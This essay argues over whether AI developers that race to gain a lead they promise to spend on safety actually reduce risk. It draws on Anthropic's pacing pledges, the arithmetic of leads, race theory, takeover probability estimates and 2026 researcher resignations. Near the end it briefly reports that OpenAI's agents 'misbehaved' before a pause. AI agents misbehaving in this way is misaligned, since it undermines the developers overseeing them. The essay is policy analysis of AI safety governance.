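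Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't know this, because they never saw the original November date and because Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to end the delay.

The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Amodei had said in September that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, so these releases are consistent with what he said. A company can also delay its next pretraining run while selling models it has already trained. But this defence makes the sacrifice look smaller, since Anthropic gave up little of what it could have sold that autumn.

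Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to the Associated Press. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

Tech Trenches also contrasts the essay with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise that part, and Amodei now says in his essay that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. He asks for much more in the essay than the draft included,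 though he doesn't name a bill that would put the speed limit into law.

It is easier to verify that rivals have released models than that any developer has paused. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Two months earlier, Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Another Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wants to slow.

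The 14-day rule is harder to check than the training delay, because Anthropic has to decide which research is safety work and which is capabilities work. Experiments on how a model reasons, for example, could be both. Amodei says an embedded evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone is checking. METR already has staff inside Anthropic with broad access. They could compare the date each new model finished training with a record of the research jobs that used it, and publish the result without revealing how the model works.

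## The objection that the argument licenses racing

An evaluator with a record of research jobs could check whether a company had waited before using a new model. The record wouldn't show whether the company should have hurried to build that model in the first place. Critics object that the case for spending a lead gives every developer a reason to hurry:

1. A developer can spend a lead only if it has one, so it must first get ahead.
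2. It gets ahead by working faster, and its rivals speed up in response.
3. Several developers each believe that they are the careful one, so they all do this.
4. When the time comes to stop, rivals are close, and each developer decides to wait until it is further ahead.

The argument then recommends speed now and restraint at a later time that may never come.

More than one developer has seen itself as the careful one, though at most one company can be the most careful. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later made public in their lawsuit, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Both men helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. Dubach summarises their view as being that powerful AI was coming regardless, so careful developers had to be at the frontier.

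One developer may still be right that it is more careful than its rivals. According to a count Mowshowitz reprints, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the July letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab. But worried employees don't guarantee a careful company. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture, but says many people there expect to muddle through because they run things better than their rivals.

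A company can cite a close rival as a reason to continue, whatever the size of its lead. It can say that a one-month lead is too short to be useful, or that a six-month lead is too rare to waste. Anthropic's rewritten policy allows both answers, since it requires a delay only while the lead is "significant" and gives no number. In a June 2026 report that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Anthropic also said that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. A company with close rivals can always doubt that it can be. Mowshowitz doesn't expect developers to be as reckless as they could be, but he also doubts that they will often spend their whole lead on safety.

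Stopping may get harder the longer a company waits. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the story of AI's success, so a company that stops late may disappoint many more people.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they will need to slow down later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Stein-Perlman's opposite advice, to save a lead for the end, assumes that a company will be able to slow down the first time it needs to, which Christiano doubts.

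### Six months lost for two gained

Suppose a company would normally reach a dangerous capability in month 36, two months ahead of its nearest rival. By spending more on computing power and research, it gets there in month 30. Its rival speeds up in response and copies some of its methods, arriving in month 34 instead of 38, so the company's lead doubles to four months. The table also includes a company that gains the same two months of lead by slowing its rival.

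| What the company does | Company reaches the capability | Rival reaches it | Lead | First dangerous system if the company spends its whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its normal pace | Month 36 | Month 38 | 2 months | Month 38 |
| Speeds up | Month 30 | Month 34 | 4 months | Month 34 |
| Slows its rival | Month 36 | Month 40 | 4 months | Month 40 |

Speeding up gives the company two more months of lead but leaves the world six fewer months to prepare. Even if the company then spends its whole lead on safety, the first dangerous system arrives four months earlier than if it had kept its normal pace and spent the shorter lead. If it doesn't stop at all, the system arrives six months earlier.

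The trade can still lower risk if time at the end is valuable enough and the company is likely enough to use it. Let w be the number of ordinary months of safety research that one month at the end is worth, and p the chance that the company really stops. Speeding up costs six ordinary months and adds two late ones with probability p, so it increases the total amount of research only when

pw > 3.

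Larsen and colleagues guessed that a month at the end might be worth 5 to 10 ordinary months. If it is worth 5, the company must be at least 60% likely to stop, and if it is worth 10, at least 30% likely. These figures assume that everyone who works on safety can use the company's new model. If only half of them can and the others work at their old rate, a late month is worth between 3 and 5.5 ordinary ones. The company would then have to be certain to stop if the value is 3, and at least 55% likely to stop if it is 5.5.

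A longer lead could also matter because it gives the company just enough time to finish the safety work. Suppose the safeguards need three months of work that nobody can do before the dangerous model exists, so a two-month lead is too short and a four-month lead is enough. But the company must also make up for the six months of ordinary research that the world lost. If w is 10, this takes about 18 more days, and the work still fits into four months. If w is 5, it takes about 36 more days, and even the four-month lead is too short. A company that speeds up for this reason is betting that it can predict the length of the safety work to within a few weeks.

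The rival's reaction matters even more. If the rival matches the company's whole effort, the lead goes back to two months and the world has lost six months without any gain in lead. In general, a company that brings the danger forward by *a* months to gain *g* months of lead needs *pw* to be greater than *a/g*. If it could gain two months of lead by bringing the danger forward by one, *pw* would only need to be above one half, which is much easier to meet.

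The argument so far covers only research. The six lost months would also have been useful for lawmaking and public debate, which AI assistants are unlikely to speed up as much as research.

### Arms races and suicide races

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of being in one, and of someone winning it. Talk alone can do harm, because people who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and to see others as opponents. The two researchers wanted their field to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation and responsible progress.

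Developers that worry about racing have used the same language. In a 2025 statement, Amodei said Anthropic had supported President Trump's efforts to expand US energy supplies "in order to win the AI race". That July, Anthropic had called strict export controls and transparency standards crucial for "securing American AI leadership". The White House had named its plan *Winning the Race*, so Anthropic was partly repeating its audience's words. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning still applies, because a rival that hears a careful company talk about winning has another reason to hurry.

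Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* opens with two possible responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world and kills everyone. One is to build a machine that takes over the world first without killing anyone, and the other is to try to prevent people from building such machines, at least while nobody can tell how dangerous they are. She thought people worried about AI had neglected the second response, partly because they assumed AI was an arms race.

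The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the contest to build AGI is a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He was attacking the "entente" strategy, which Amodei had endorsed that month, in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and equipment from its adversaries. Tegmark thought the coalition was deluding itself because nobody was on course to learn how to control AGI in time. He wanted countries to set binding safety standards and build "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes.

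If Tegmark is right about control, a lead of a few months would be nearly worthless however the company got it, because no pause of that length would make AGI safe. The objection doesn't need a claim that strong. Someone who thinks careful work could make AGI safe can reject his conclusion and still worry that racing leaves too little time for that work.

Between these two extremes, whether racing reduces the total risk of extinction depends on the probabilities. In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk is 50% if one's own side wins and 60% if the competitor does. With an even chance of winning, the total risk is 55%. If racing raises the chance of winning to 75%, the total falls to 52.5%. But if the hurry also adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk from the winner's system, whoever wins, racing increases the total risk.

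In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued that the assumptions used to justify a national race also give reason to avoid one. People who want the US to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally and understand this. On those assumptions, a country that believes it is losing has a reason to attack before the winner finishes. Katzke and Futerman thought a race would also make loss of control more likely and endanger liberal democracy, even in the country that won.

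They concluded that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best if both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will. For example, if each side values joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, racing together at 3 and holding back alone at 0, it does better to hold back when it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. Talk of a race is harmful because it lowers that estimate.

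The problem of trust applies to companies as well as countries, but the danger of war applies only to countries, because companies don't have armies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, which suggests that at least some of their leaders would prefer joint restraint to winning. A developer that speeds up to gain a lead it can spend on safety makes such restraint harder to arrange, because its rivals can see that it is speeding up but can't see that it intends to stop.

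### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic did understand, but was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

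The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he didn't dismiss it as fake, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone to build such systems. He also put the burden of proof on the company that races, writing that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

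Forlini (2026) criticized him in Fortune for not saying what anyone should do about it. His thread did give a brief answer. He thought agreements between US companies to pace themselves had become more realistic since the attack on Hugging Face, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before his first shares were due to vest. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right, since a sincere person can misjudge how much difference his employer's restraint would make.

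Evan Hubinger, who had defended conditional pauses in 2023, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about what recursive self-improvement would produce. Fortune (2026) counted him as one of two current employees who confirmed some of what Coxon had written.

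The two men therefore agreed that Anthropic was taking part in something extremely dangerous without knowing how to make it safe. Staying makes sense if the company will do better than whoever would take the lead in its place, and if people inside can still influence when it stops. Coxon rejected at least the idea that this justified racing. Hubinger doesn't say in his statement which of these considerations kept him there.

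Other resignations in 2026 bear less directly on racing. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February over what he called a "whole series of interconnected crises", as reported in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction but thinks OpenAI's culture fails on ordinary safety. If he is right about the culture, that counts against the belief that a company will stop when its own tests show that it should, because stopping depends on people who take such results seriously.

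### What the replies defend

The most common reply is that others would build the technology anyway. This is meant to support the assumption that a careful company does little to bring the danger forward. In the example, suppose rivals alone would have moved the dangerous point forward by five of the six months. The company's own effort then brings it forward by only one month, which is worth accepting for two extra months of lead.

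Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five US companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. With so few companies, the race would probably continue if one dropped out, but each is large enough to affect its speed. The reply that the race would continue anyway is circular if every company uses it, because what each calls inevitable depends partly on the others' decisions to continue. The reply works best for a company whose rivals would have gone just as fast without it, and the leading company is least able to claim that.

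Another reply is that a careful leader shapes rules and norms, which would make being ahead valuable even if the company never paused. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block model releases, when few people in politics wanted this.

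Tegmark disagrees about the industry as a whole. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he said that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. He called Anthropic perhaps the most striking case of a company giving in to the incentives, because it had talked the most about safety. Amodei's examples fairly answer the charge of stalling, though the draft bill that leaked in October weakens that answer. The examples don't show that Anthropic needed to be first, since a company in close second can lobby too.

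One reply is that a company can gain a lead without speeding up, either by chance or by slowing its rivals. A research team may happen to choose the method that works. A company can also guard its secrets, stop rivals from distilling its models or support export controls. In the table, the company that slows its rival gains the same two months of lead as the one that speeds up. With a full pause, slowing the rival delays the first dangerous system to month 40, while speeding up brings it forward to month 34. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how his support for export controls fitted with his old warnings about racing, he answered that the two "aren't really opposed". The table shows how that can be true, provided the rival doesn't respond by working faster.

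This reply also limits the objection to companies that cite a future pause as their reason for speeding up today. A company that is already ahead can't undo the work that got it there, and the objection gives it no reason to keep racing. It should still use its lead to work on safety.

None of these replies shows that the company will stop. Even if rivals cannot be stopped, the company has written excellent rules, and its lead has done the world no harm, it could still continue past the dangerous point.

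### Conduct that would count as evidence

A company that intends to spend its lead on safety and one that only wants to win will look alike for most of the race. Both hire the best researchers, buy computing power and say that safety matters. Their behavior should differ when restraint would put them at a disadvantage.

| Situation | A company using safety as a licence to race | A company gaining a lead in order to spend it |
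|---|---|---|
| Before the dangerous point | Never says how large a lead would be enough | Publishes a figure and keeps to it |
| Its lead grows | Uses the extra months to get further ahead | Slows its work on new capabilities |
| It wants a longer lead | Buys more speed | Starts with security and secrecy |
| A rival overtakes it | Spends whatever it takes to regain first place | Considers whether the rival is careful enough to support |
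| A proposed law would bind it | Weakens the parts that could stop its own models | Supports them |

Anthropic's record is mixed. Calvin's list of its conduct includes computing deals worth $500 billion, a team to design its own chips and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. But the objection is about ordinary business at the frontier. The timing is a better defence, and it can be tested against the company's spending in 2027.

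In September an opinion column in Infobae noted that Amodei had promised only one unilateral step, which was to let outsiders watch. It argued that Anthropic would keep training at the speed of the race, "now with witnesses", until others agreed to slow down. The training delay that Amodei announced in November partly answers this objection, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else to act, although the delay probably put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

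The spring of 2026 was a harder test because Anthropic, by Amodei's account, then had a lead of several months. It withheld Mythos but kept developing other models. OpenAI paused more fully in September, but only after its agents had misbehaved. Neither company has yet used a clear lead to stop before reaching a danger it foresaw.
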